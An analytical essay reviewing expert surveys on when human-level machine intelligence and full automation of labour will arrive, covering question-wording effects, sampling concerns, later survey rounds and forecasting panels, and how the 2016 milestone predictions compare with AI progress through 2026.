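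That isn't what happened. Among people who named years, the median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years. Among people who started from dates, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was only 30%. (A typing error had put 40 years in this question instead of 50, which by luck made the comparison exact.)

To see how large the difference is, suppose HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year. If there is a 30% chance that it arrives within 40 years, there is a 70% chance of still waiting, and the time until that falls to 50% is

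40 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.7) ≈ 78 years.

One wording gave 40 years and the other about 78. The participants were split at random, so the two halves should have held similar views.

The numbers in the question may act as hints. Someone asked for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely must imagine it as nearly certain by some date, whereas someone who sees "10 years" and "20 years" can write two small percentages and then a somewhat larger one. Grace and colleagues found the same effect in all their prediction questions. Earlier forecasting research had also found it but gave no clear guidance on which wording produced more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results from both.

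They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to show how the chance of HLMI rises over time, then averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. This differs from the median of the dates people named, which is one reason the paper gives 45 years when the simple median is 40.

### What the researchers predicted

The overall forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. For the full automation of labour, it was a 50% chance within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20.

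This gap is hard to defend. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. The gap appears under both wordings in the simple medians that AI Impacts published.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
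| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

Together, these answers would mean that machines can do every task ten years before they can do the job of an AI researcher. Under the fixed-date wording, HLMI within 20 years was a thousand times as likely as full automation. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so no one had to contradict themselves. But a forecaster who relies on the survey has to choose between dates that are a lifetime apart, and the survey gives no reason to prefer the earlier one.

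Several things may have contributed to the gap between the two forecasts. Respondents who estimated when full automation would arrive had just thought about surgeons, AI researchers and the hardest job they could name, which may have reminded them how much remained to be done. In later rounds of the survey, and perhaps in this one, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking of adoption, although both questions concern only feasibility. A commenter on the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* expected full automation to come slightly later for this reason, since adoption follows feasibility. The lag before adoption could explain a gap of some years, but not one of 77 years.

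Forecasts also differed greatly by region. Researchers with first degrees from Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Neither citation count nor years in the field made a clear difference.

The median participant gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI, the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and a 5% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Two thirds of participants thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and a tenth thought it had progressed more slowly. Hanson's six specialists had mostly seen no acceleration, but the typical career in the 2016 survey had lasted only six years and coincided with the rise of deep learning.

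### Objections to the survey

Almost four fifths of the people on the list did not reply, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to. Grace and her colleagues had tried to prevent this by paying participants and leaving the subject out of the invitation. They also compared public information about those who replied and those who did not, and called the differences small, though those who replied had about 40% fewer citations on average (2,740 against 4,528) and 2.5 years less experience. These differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since neither citations nor experience predicted what people said about HLMI. The comparison cannot show whether the two groups held different opinions for other reasons.

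A review in Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) considered the 2016 sample much more typical of the field than Müller and Bostrom's because it did not rely on futurist conferences. However, machine-learning researchers are only part of the AI field. Grace and colleagues pointed to Walsh's survey for reassurance, since its medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists were close to their comparable figure of 2057. They described his question as almost identical to theirs. But Walsh had used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which they considered less demanding, and his experts still gave slightly later dates. If a much easier target does not bring the dates forward, respondents may not be paying close attention to the definition. In that case, the later dates in 2016, compared with the earlier surveys, may be due more to who answered than to the stricter wording.

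It is also doubtful whether people who are good at AI research are good at predicting its progress. Grace and colleagues cited a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. They replied that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, that the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess, and that forecasters could eventually be judged by their predictions of near-term milestones.

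The first two points are weaker than they sound. Regular trends help only if people use them, and averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not shared ones, such as the wording effects. Eight years later the team was more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the later surveys that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025, reported signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. It took the wording effects as evidence that even the averages may be a poor guide. In effect, it treated the answers as weak evidence, still worth having alongside trends, historical cases and professional forecasters because researchers are familiar with the technology. Grace had taken a similar view of the older predictions in 2015, when she expected them to be somewhat informative and saw few better sources.

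### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, keeping most of the questions. The 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) kept the mistaken "40 years" so that the results would stay comparable. It also invited comments on how respondents had interpreted the HLMI question and which considerations had mattered to them, both of which Grace had wanted to know in 2015.

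| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

A separate survey in 2019 had also given an expected date of 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers contacted for the first time held much the same views as people who had taken the 2016 survey. The expected date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022. Contrary to the old joke that AI is always the same distance away, the wait shortened by about a year each year, as it should if events go as expected.

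The predicted date for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. During that time, ChatGPT was released and governments began to discuss regulating AI. The 2023 team had written to authors from six publication venues instead of two, so the change might have come from asking different people. But when Grace and colleagues reanalysed the answers by venue, the HLMI date from authors at the two original conferences differed from the others' by only about three months, so the shift in opinion appears to be real.

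It is less clear that the researchers had learned anything important about the date. They had known about rapid progress in language models before ChatGPT made them famous, yet a single year's news moved their forecast far more than the previous six years had. Either the earlier forecasts had given the trend too little weight, as later progress suggests, or the later ones overreacted to a vivid example.

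The wording of the question still affected the answers. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, people asked to name years expected HLMI in 29 years, while people asked about fixed dates expected it in 46. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34 years. Both had fallen by 12 years, leaving the 17-year difference unchanged, so the surveys seem better for tracking changes in opinion than for estimating when HLMI will arrive. The predicted gap between HLMI and full automation fell from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023.

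Repeating the survey also resolved the puzzle of Hanson's results by showing that his method does not by itself produce late dates. The 2023 participants estimated how far their own area had come toward human-level ability since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI when participants dated it directly and more than 200 years in Hanson's conversations. Hanson had spoken to about ten people, in different fields and before most of the progress in deep learning. The 19-year figure is not a forecast of HLMI, though, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

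The raw answers show how hard people found the task. In 2023, 206 participants gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and the team removed those answers. It treated "never" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 it had used the latest year that anyone else had given. The team reported that the exact upper limit made no difference in 2023.

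The share of respondents who thought society should give work on AI safety higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout.

### Newer forecasting panels

Others have since tried to deal with the problem of forecasting skill by asking the same people repeatedly and checking their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three well-known benchmarks, so general forecasting skill apparently did not prevent this mistake.

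*Introducing LEAP: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and outcompeting any software engineer. A reader pointed out that the experts had actually been asked what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. If every expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and that the whole panel will recognise it when it comes, the average answer to either question is 30%. But if experts expect the panel to disagree even in 2030, their answers partly reflect that disagreement. The institute corrected the wording of its report.

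*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a later round in which the panel predicted the length of software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of eight hours by 2030. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% reliability. The results are not directly comparable, because METR used a lower reliability threshold and a newer set of tasks, but the expert forecast for 2030 now looks slow.

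Participants in an online forecasting exercise for 2025 were much more optimistic, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their median forecasts for AI benchmarks were about right. The organisers add in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention. One year of good benchmark forecasts is some evidence for the group's judgement, but little evidence about when HLMI will arrive, which also depends on things benchmarks don't measure.

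### The 2016 milestones and events by late 2026

Ten years have passed since the 2016 survey, long enough to compare some of the milestone forecasts with what happened. In the table, the expected year comes from the combined forecast, and the last column gives the median answer from respondents who were given fixed dates.

| Milestone | Expected year (50% chance) | Chance by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 55% |
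| Write simple, readable Python code from a description and examples | 2024 | 50% |
| Write a school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 | 25% |
| Write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | About 2060 | 5% |

Researchers' forecasts for simple code and essays were fairly accurate, though the predicted dates were slightly too late, since chatbots were doing both by 2023. The 2016 forecast had laundry folding arriving around 2022, but researchers surveyed in 2023 still put it some years ahead. This fits the survey's wider record, in which forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 had moved later in the newer surveys. It doesn't prove that the 2016 laundry forecast failed, because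 the form gave respondents no way to say that a task was already done.

AI reached the mathematics milestones decades earlier than forecast. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In October 2026 OpenAI published papers with solutions to, or progress on, 372 research problems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had mostly given its model a single prompt for each problem it tried. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. Systems that can do this are well beyond the level of the Putnam competition, whose problems have known solutions.

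The milestone for theorems also required the machine to come up with the statements it proves. In these cases people had mostly chosen the problems and, for the Riemann hypothesis, guided the work, so a strict judge might give only partial credit. But the researchers in 2016 expected something like this in about 2060, and a dispute over that requirement does not explain a gap of more than thirty years.

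A 5% forecast is not proved wrong when the event happens, and with 32 milestones a few surprises were likely. The more serious mistake is about the order of events. In 2023, only three years before these results, the participants still expected a best-selling AI novel about 20 years before publishable theorems or the solution of a famous open problem. It is hard to test whether a machine can write such a novel, because sales depend on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing. But the forecast was wrong either way, because a machine would have had to write the novel in about 2006 for it to come 20 years before the mathematics.
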